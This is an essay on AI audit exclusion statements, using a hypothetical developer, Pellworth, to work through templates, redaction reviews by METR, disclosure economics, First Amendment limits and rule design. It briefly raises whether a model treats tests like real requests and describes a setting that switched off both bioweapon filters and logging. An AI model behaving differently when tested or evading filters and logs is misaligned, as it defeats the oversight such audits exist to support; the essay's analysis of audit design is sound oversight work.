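Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to have a scope section that names the excluded risks and types of information and explains each exclusion. The report would also state its level of assurance and any reservations the auditor has. They also recommend checking assessments against a standard called AEF-1, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope, limits on access and constraints on publication.

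*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer checklist to accompany the results of an AI evaluation. It includes questions about which aspects of the system the evaluation excluded, which ones the auditor couldn't access, whether time or computing power ran short, what the public version will omit, and what changes would make the findings obsolete.

They then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each covered such matters. Eighteen acknowledged some limitations, ten of them only minimally. Only seven gave any information about the auditors' access and resources, and none covered this fully. No report stated the conditions under which its findings would expire.

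The figure for access is low partly because of the sample. Thirteen of the 20 documents were written by developers about their own models, and a company has less reason to explain what access it gave itself. Even so, only three of the seven reports by outside evaluators covered access. (Reports were scored on disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for review even if it disclosed that nobody had reviewed it.) Of 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two called for reporting the auditor's access.

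Staufer and colleagues also interviewed people who commission, write and use evaluations. One explanation for the missing details was lack of time, and two interviewees said policymakers often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Both are reasons to keep an exclusion statement short. The full checklist runs to several pages, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it could burden small organizations.

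### A template

The template below has eight entries for each exclusion. Unlike the checklist, it also covers who wanted the part left out and how large that part is.

| Entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Component | The part left out, with its version and where it runs |
| Kind of exclusion | Legal exclusion, agreed exclusion or access limitation |
| Who asked for it | The developer, the auditor, a supplier, or nobody if the law made the exclusion |
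| Reason | The reason given, and whether the auditor accepts it |
| Share affected | The share of use or risk, and where the figure comes from |
| Effect on the conclusion | What the reader can no longer rely on, with a range if the auditor can calculate one |
| Substitute evidence | Anything else the auditor examined on the same question, and who selected it |
| Date of review | When someone will look at the exclusion again, and what would bring that date forward |

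The statement should identify who asked for each exclusion, because a developer with something to hide may ask for exclusions more often than others do. An auditor may be reluctant to name a client. The two sides should agree in the contract to include this information, because agreement will be much harder to reach after a refusal.

The entry on how an excluded part affects the audit's conclusion is the hardest to write and the one most readers need. If the auditor can't calculate a range for the effect, a plain sentence is enough, such as "we can't tell whether the filters work for customers who write their own system prompts". An auditor who can't write such a sentence probably hasn't worked out what the conclusion depends on.

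### Pellworth's statement in two versions

Suppose Pellworth promises in its framework that its model will answer fewer than 2% of harmful requests. The auditor tested the consumer app and the business interface, but Pellworth blocked access to its internal agents. The auditor could write two versions of the entry on the agents, one for the public and one for the regulator.

| Entry | Public version | Regulator's version |
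|---|---|---|
| Component | Internal agents running version 4.2 of the model | The same, with a list of the 31 company systems the agents can change |
| Kind of exclusion | Access limitation, from April 16, 2029 | The same |
| Who asked for it | Pellworth's management | The head of research; the board upheld the refusal on May 9 |
| Reason | Pellworth said testing would expose unreleased research. We offered a way to avoid this, and Pellworth declined it | The agents were working on Pellworth's next model. We offered to test a separate copy with no access to that work |
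| Share affected | About 5% of harmful requests, on Pellworth's figures, which we did not check. The agents can do more damage per request than the app | The same, and the figure comes from one week in February. The 31 systems include storage for model weights |
| Effect on the conclusion | We can't confirm the 2% promise for all channels. The overall rate is between 0.85% and 5.85%, and Pellworth breaks the promise if the agents answer 23% or more of harmful requests | The same |
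| Substitute evidence | On 20 days that we chose, records showed the app's filters running on the agents, with some exceptions. We did not test the filters there | The same, with the dates and the two filter rules that staff can switch off |
| Date of review | October 31, 2029, or earlier if the agents gain new powers | The same, with the name of the executive who must restore access |

The public version omits the list of systems and the filter rules that staff can switch off, because an intruder could use both. It still says that the filtering has exceptions. A public version that read "the app's filters run on the agents" would withhold the same details but mislead the reader.

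Both versions describe the effect on the conclusion identically, as they usually should. This part contains a percentage range and no detail about how the agents work, so Pellworth would struggle to show that it reveals a secret.

One more sentence in both versions would help, because the 5% figure comes from a single week. If the agents actually receive 15% of harmful requests and the other two channels shrink in proportion, the tested channels contribute about 0.76%, and Pellworth breaks its promise once the agents answer about 8%, which is much easier to reach than 23%.

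Pellworth's other entries can be shorter. The one on training might read:

"We agreed to exclude reward signals from the audit. Pellworth proposed this because it makes no commitments about them in its framework. In calculating our figures, we assumed that the model treats our tests like real requests, and we had no training records to check that assumption. We will propose including the reward signals in the 2030 audit."

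For a legal exclusion, a few lines are enough:

"We did not audit Pellworth's incident reports to the state. The law excludes them from the audit, and nobody asked for the exclusion. This does not affect our conclusion, but we did not check whether Pellworth reported incidents on time."

The auditor should write both versions. If Pellworth receives only the full version, it will have to redact it for publication and may remove more than it needs to. The regulator's version would be voluntary in Illinois, where the developer can send the state the same redacted report it publishes. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

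### An outside reviewer's comments on redactions

Someone who has seen the omitted text can tell readers whether it matters. In October 2025, for example, METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance.

In its 2026 report on four companies, METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". A reader needs to know both whether a redaction is justified and whether it affects the conclusion, because a company can have a good reason to remove evidence that the conclusion depends on.

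In METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to a German translation of the report's opening in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended substantially on what it removed. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

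Disclosing the redactions still helped readers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi could point out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. A forecaster using the report can therefore rely more on its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled than on its finding that nothing seems likely to slow it down.

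Counting redactions is a poor way to judge how much a report leaves out. METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from its public sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. When METR later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found no such redactions, but the section relied on evidence that Anthropic had not included.

A reviewer's comment on what was removed can be brief and give away very little. Lucas Sato of METR listed what had been removed from an evaluation involving OpenAI, including details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the removals had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

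METR's agreement for its team inside Anthropic allows redactions only in areas such as customer data and legally privileged information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If the contract sets these categories in advance, readers can rule out some explanations for a missing paragraph, which they couldn't do if the company could remove anything non-public.

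An Illinois auditor may need a contract term that permits any such comment, because the act lets the developer impose confidentiality requirements to protect its secrets. A sensible term would grant at least the two rights METR had in the acceleration study. A comment from METR, which takes no payment for its assessments, deserves more weight than the same comment from an auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again.

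Anthropic has also tried using one of its own models, Mythos 5, as a reviewer, giving it access to internal documents and asking it to assess the honesty of the August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian-language article, reports that the review found the document mostly candid, but also found that one section was more reassuring than the full record allowed and that the most informative incident was missing. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. Readers now know that an important incident is missing, though a review by the company's own model is no substitute for an independent one.

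### How a statement can fail

An auditor can fill in every entry and still tell the reader almost nothing. For example, "Our work was limited to the information made available to us" is true of every audit. If a sentence would be just as true in a report on a different developer, it is boilerplate, and the auditor should replace or cut it. EY's caveat about YouTube's algorithms was more specific, but its place under "Inherent limitations" made it easy to mistake for boilerplate.

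A statement can also fail by hiding who imposed the limit. "Access to the agents was not available during the engagement" might mean that Pellworth refused, that a supplier's server was down or that the auditor ran out of time. Auditors can mostly avoid this by making a person or company the subject of the sentence, as in "Pellworth refused us access to the agents."

If the developer redacts the exclusion list itself, readers may not know that an exclusion exists. Numbering the entries helps, because a reader who sees entries 1, 2 and 4 can ask about entry 3. It would be better for the contract to let the developer remove details from an entry but never the component's general name, the kind of exclusion or the effect on the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes about redactions to arbitration.

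The summary can also omit the audit's limits. In Illinois, the developer publishes a high-level summary of the findings, and the act doesn't require the summary to mention any gap. Pellworth could write "an independent auditor found that we substantially complied" and omit "except for any failures in the internal agents". This might break the act's ban on misleading statements about compliance with the framework, but Pellworth could reply that it acted in good faith and that the full sentence was on page 40 of the report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that the company's summary is fair. The auditor could refuse unless the exception appears in the same sentence as the conclusion.

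An overlong statement has much the same effect. If Pellworth's auditor listed 150 exclusions in alphabetical order, the meeting-room bot might come before the reward signals. The list should start with the exclusions that change the conclusion, and the rest can go in an appendix.

An exclusion that nobody knows about is the hardest failure to prevent. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors used the platforms, and Anthropic later searched their conversations and found no clear malicious use. Its February 2026 risk report had not treated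 the platforms as a source of risk, so an auditor who worked from that report would have had no reason to list them among the excluded parts.

The cause was a setting meant only for Anthropic's employees, which turned off both the filters and the logging, so checking the logs for unfiltered conversations would have found nothing. An auditor who compared the number of conversations Anthropic had stored with the number its filters had checked would probably have noticed a difference of 133 million.

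An exclusion statement should therefore explain how the auditor looked for missing parts. Pellworth's might begin: "We checked Pellworth's list of places where the model runs against its computing bills and stored conversations for March 2029. We found two tools missing from the list and added them to the audit. We did not check other months."

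## Should publication of the exclusions be required by law?

A hospital can't use an auditor's exclusion statement without seeing it. The Illinois act gives developers 30 days to publish the redacted audit report, as the law firm Akerman explains, but doesn't require the report to include an exclusion statement. A legislature could change this in several ways, some of which it could combine.

| Option | What Pellworth's customers would learn about the untested internal agents |
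|---|---|
| Full public list | Everything, including which company systems the agents can change and which filter rules staff can switch off |
| Public list by category, with details for the regulator | That Pellworth refused access to the agents, and what this does to the 2% promise |
| Disclosure to the regulator only | Nothing, unless the regulator acts |
| The auditor's word that nothing material was left out | That the auditor would not give its word, but perhaps not why |
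| No rule | Whatever Pellworth and the auditor choose to tell them |
| A ban on excluding certain parts | That the auditor tested the agents, or that Pellworth broke the law |

### Who supports what

No legislator, developer, trade body or civil society group appears to have taken a public position on whether the law should make an AI auditor's exclusions public. Their documents on related questions give some idea of where they might stand.

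Brundage and colleagues come closest to the second option, since they want reports to name what the auditor excluded, with a redacted or summarized version for the public. But they write only that auditors and companies "can" publish such versions, and their eight recommended next steps don't include a law requiring it. They also wouldn't ban exclusions, and accept that an individual audit may focus on one area as long as all the audits together cover the developers' digital systems, hardware and governance. Someone would have to check that combined coverage, which is much easier if the exclusions are public.

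In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require an independent evaluator to review each developer's risk report and publish the review. According to a legislative committee's analysis collected by CalMatters, the review would address whether the company's redactions were appropriate and whether they were material. The evaluator couldn't disclose secrets such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but could publish nearly anything else, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. The evaluator would therefore be allowed, but not required, to tell the public that a company had refused access to its agents.

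California and federal bills have proposed several of these options for audit results in general. An early version of California's SB 53 would have sent the results to the Attorney General. AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions that was still pending in July 2026, would give the public a high-level summary of the auditor's feedback. The draft federal Great American AI Act would have a government center receive the results and publish periodic reports on the aggregate findings. A hospital might learn from such a report that four of ten audits had left out training data, without learning which four.

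The trade bodies mostly worry about confidentiality and about the auditors. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups want auditors to have a duty to protect trade secrets and other business information unless the law compels disclosure. They also want standards that would let the public evaluate audit reports and rely on them. The public can hardly do either without knowing what a report left out, though the groups probably didn't mean this as an argument for a public list of exclusions.

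The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed California's SB 813 even after legislators had made the audits clearly voluntary. It prefers that companies assess the impact of their own systems, and its letter doesn't mention publishing exclusions. The Alliance also complained that the legislature hadn't determined what an audit should evaluate. A minimum scope set by law would address that complaint. OpenAI is a member of the Alliance but supported the Illinois act, so a trade body's letter is weak evidence of what each member thinks.

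Supporters of auditing have said just as little about the question. Deb (2026), writing for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, endorsed both of California's auditing bills without mentioning exclusions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that the companies building AI systems shouldn't also decide what the public knows about them. That argument would favor a public list, but the institute was writing about training data. A second committee analysis collected by CalMatters quotes a federal agency's 2024 recommendation that auditors disclose their methodological choices so that others can evaluate their work. This recommendation is probably the closest any government body has come to asking for published exclusions.

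Dario Amodei's June 2026 essay supports a version of the last option. He would require outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. An audit under such a law could not leave out any of these risks, but an auditor might still cover all four without seeing any training records.

### What readers would gain

Readers who don't know about an exclusion tend to overrate a clean report. Suppose auditors concluded that Pellworth and a rival had both "substantially complied", but only the rival's auditor examined internal use. A hospital choosing between them would see identical conclusions. A published list of exclusions would let the hospital, or an insurer setting premiums for both companies, quickly see the difference.

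The companies would be fairly easy to compare because there are so few of them. Akerman expects the Illinois act to reach perhaps a dozen developers. If each auditor reported on the eight parts of a developer's work, from training data to outside suppliers, there would be only 96 entries for the whole industry, which would fit on one page.

The entries have to be specific enough to differ between developers, though. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI also names broad groups. Most large developers could probably post something similar, so a customer can't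 learn much by comparing the summaries. Listing an audit exclusion as "some training materials" would have the same problem.

Publication might also discourage needless exclusions. A research manager may refuse an auditor access just to save trouble. If the refusal will appear on the company's website, a director may ask whether it is worth the embarrassment. There is little evidence of how often this would work. Gaps persisted in the second round of published audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, but many came from the auditors' own policy on open investigations, and embarrassing the platform was unlikely to change that policy.

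### Whether silence is enough

Some economists would say no law is needed, because customers will treat silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose the auditors of five developers examined 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the systems that a hospital cares about, and each developer can prove its figure. If nobody publishes, the hospital assumes the average, 60%, so the developers at 100% and 80% would do better by publishing. The remaining three average 40%, so the developer at 60% publishes too. That leaves an average of 30%, so the developer at 40% also publishes. The hospital can then work out that the last developer is at 20%.

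This process is called unraveling, and it can stop early if publishing harms the developer. Suppose that publishing its list harms each developer as much as losing 25 points of the hospital's estimate would, perhaps because the list helps competitors. The developer at 100% still publishes. The others average 50%, so the one at 80% publishes too. The remaining three average 40%. The developer at 60% would gain only 20 points by publishing, so it stays silent, and the hospital can't tell it from the one at 20%.

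Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling also fails when outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose the case where publishing costs nothing also includes five more developers with the same range of figures, but their auditors never made a list of exclusions, so they have nothing to publish. If the two worst developers that do have lists, at 40% and 20%, also stay silent, the hospital sees seven silent developers, whose figures average about 51%. Both benefit from staying silent, even though the hospital reasons correctly.

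Illinois has much the same problem, because its auditors don't have to list the exclusions. The hospital in this example at least suspects that something is missing, but a hospital that takes every clean report at face value will credit any developer that discloses no exclusions with 100%, so no developer gains anything by disclosing a lower figure.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people are too trusting even when they know someone is holding something back. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player see a number from 1 to 5 and choose whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player could hide the number but not lie about it, and earned more if the guess was high. The second earned more for guessing accurately. In theory, first players should show any number above 1, but they often hid low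 numbers, and the guesses about hidden numbers were too high on average. Second players became more skeptical when they repeatedly saw the true number after guessing.

Hospitals rarely get that kind of feedback. They may wait years to learn what an auditor didn't examine, if they ever do. Unlike the players, they often don't know that anything is hidden, so the experiment may understate the problem for ordinary readers of audits. A large insurer with its own experts would probably do better.

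A law could fix much of this by requiring every auditor to fill in the same list, even if every line is marked "examined". Customers could then reasonably treat a blank line as a bad sign, because it would have no innocent explanation.

### The objections, at two levels of detail

The objections to publication depend heavily on whether the law requires companies to publish only the category of each exclusion or the specifics as well. For Pellworth, a category entry might be "Pellworth refused access to its internal agents", while the specifics would include which filter rules its staff can switch off.

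| Objection | Category entry | Specifics |
|---|---|---|
| It guides attackers | Weak, with a few exceptions | Strong |
| It reveals trade secrets | Weak, unless a project's existence is secret | Often strong |
| It misleads lay readers | Moderate | Strong |
| It leads to narrower audits | Strong if the list covers only the agreed scope, weak if it covers fixed parts | The same |

A thief who reads that no auditor examined Pellworth's weight security doesn't learn whether it is weak or how to get past it. A group capable of stealing weights from a frontier developer will probably test the defenses whatever is in the report. The objection that disclosure helps thieves is more serious if Pellworth is the only one of twelve developers with that gap, because attackers could then single it out. The regulator could then let Pellworth delay publishing the entry for, say, 90 days, to give it time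 to have an auditor examine its weight security.

xAI has pressed the trade-secret objection in its lawsuit against AB 2013. It argues that even a partial account of its data sources could tip off rivals about what to collect. Judge Jesus Bernal, who heard the case first, accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too abstract, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

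A category entry on an exclusion reveals less than those summaries do. A rival would learn nothing about the training data from "We did not examine the training data." A more specific entry, such as "We did not examine the agents that design Pellworth's chips," could reveal a secret if nobody outside the company knew that Pellworth was designing chips. Fixed categories avoid this problem because the auditor can write "unreleased internal systems" and send the details to the regulator.

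I would be less quick to dismiss the objection about lay readers if they were the only audience.

Insurers and hospital buyers will also read the list, and most of them can handle a page of entries. But to the public, a careful auditor who lists twelve gaps may look worse than a careless one who noticed three. Extra detail makes this problem worse. In a later experiment, Jin, Luca and Martin required players to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated the report was. Players chose complicated reports more than half the time, and readers made systematic mistakes with them. If every list has the same eight lines, a careless auditor can't look better by noticing less, and would have to sign a false statement that an item was "examined" to hide a gap.

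A fixed list of parts also addresses most of the concern about narrower audits, because narrowing the audit then adds to the reported gaps. If the law requires disclosure only of gaps within the agreed scope, as California's AB 1405 does, a developer can report fewer gaps by narrowing the audit. Developers might respond to a fixed list by letting the auditor examine every part superficially, so each entry should also state how thoroughly the auditor examined that part. Where audits are voluntary, a developer can avoid the list by not having an audit, so the rule would work best in a state that makes audits mandatory.

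### What American courts may allow

American courts treat a law that makes a company publish something as a regulation of its speech, which the First Amendment protects. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this.
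- Under the *Central Hudson* test, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the state can compel purely factual and uncontroversial commercial information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this.

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny to AB 2013. On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose among AI models, and gave the example of a consumer who wants to know whether certain medical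 data went into the training. But he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The judges appeared skeptical of the company's case at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. One of them nevertheless asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily, so a win for California might not settle whether it is constitutional.

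A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the transparency duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns. The threat to Illinois would be indirect, because the Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind the courts there, but a company could still use the reasoning in a lawsuit there.

Nine days before the hearing, the same appeals court ruled on two California climate laws, and its decision is a useful guide for drafting an exclusion rule. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, because these are facts relevant to investors. The court found that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment. One was to disclose emissions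 from sources the company doesn't own or control, which Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes as indirect upstream and downstream emissions. The other was to report on the company's climate-related financial risks, which the court considered predictive and subjective. One of the three judges would have blocked the emissions law entirely, and further review is possible.

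"The auditor did not examine Pellworth's training data" is a fact about Pellworth's own audit, so it looks more like the disclosures the court allowed. Even an entry about a cloud supplier describes what Pellworth's auditor did, so it is more closely connected to Pellworth than a supplier's emissions are. A law that made Pellworth predict what harm the gap might cause would be much riskier. Sokhansanj and Arnold likewise advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments.

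The hard case is the statement of how an exclusion affects the auditor's conclusion, such as "we can't confirm the 2% promise", because it is a professional judgment and also what readers most need. A legislature could give the auditor a right to publish that judgment and forbid the developer to block it. The developer would then not have to say anything it disagrees with. Nobody has tested this in court for AI audits, but it seems easier to defend than making the developer adopt the auditor's opinion.

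The wording of the list matters too. xAI complained that "high-level summary" was too vague, but Judge Bernal thought the phrase was probably clear enough because the statute follows it with twelve topics. That list is open-ended, which prompted the question about where the state's power ends. A closed list of parts would avoid the question. Akerman, writing before the governor signed the Illinois act, considered the act's existing disclosures mostly factual and expected courts to take little interest in it before mid-to-late 2027, so Illinois legislators have some time to add a list.

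### Designing the rule

A public list of exclusions by category, with the details going to the regulator, seems the best of the six options. It gives customers most of what they need and avoids the worst of the security and trade-secret problems. A short minimum scope for every audit would be a sensible addition, covering at least internal use and the most widely used product settings. The legislature can forbid developers and auditors from agreeing to leave these out, but it can't guarantee that auditors will always manage to test them, so an auditor who tries and fails would still need to list the gap.

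Someone has to decide which exclusions are material, but the developer has an interest in saying that few are, and the auditor may want to be hired again. For the eight fixed parts, the law can avoid this problem by requiring an entry whether or not the gap is material. The auditor would decide whether any other exclusions are material, and the regulator could order the auditor to add an entry. The developer could attach a comment but not delete anything. The auditor's statement that it left out nothing else that would change its conclusion would also be easier to trust if it appeared below the eight completed entries.

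Time limits should depend on the kind of exclusion. A one-year limit, like the Sarbanes-Oxley one for newly bought businesses, would suit a part that the auditor hadn't reached. If Pellworth refused access to its agents in 2029 and again in 2030, the second auditor shouldn't be able to give a clean opinion on any claim that depends on those agents. An exclusion made by law can't expire like this, since neither side can remove it. A supplier with its own current audit could reasonably be excluded for longer.

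The law should penalize leaving an exclusion off the list rather than the exclusion itself, because punishing exclusions would give developers and auditors more reason to hide them. It should also protect auditors who looked properly and still missed something, or they will list every conceivable gap to be safe. This protection should not cover a developer that hid a system from its auditor.

Fines alone probably won't deter companies from hiding gaps. Suppose hiding a gap helps Pellworth win a contract worth $20 million in profit, and the state catches one omission in ten. The fine would have to be $200 million to cancel the expected gain, but the Illinois act allows at most $1 million for a first violation. A duty to correct the report and notify every customer who relied on it would cost Pellworth more, because customers could then reconsider their contracts.

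None of this will work unless the regulator reads the details. It should check that each public entry fairly reflects the fuller version, and ask about exclusions that recur. It could also publish the page of 96 entries itself, so that customers don't have to assemble it from a dozen websites. In Illinois, the reports go to the state's emergency management agency, which may have few people who can judge a claim about reward signals.

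The agency could hire a second auditor to recheck two developers a year, chosen at random. With twelve developers, each would have about a 60% chance of being rechecked at least once in five years. The second auditor would start with the lines marked "examined" and ask to see the work.
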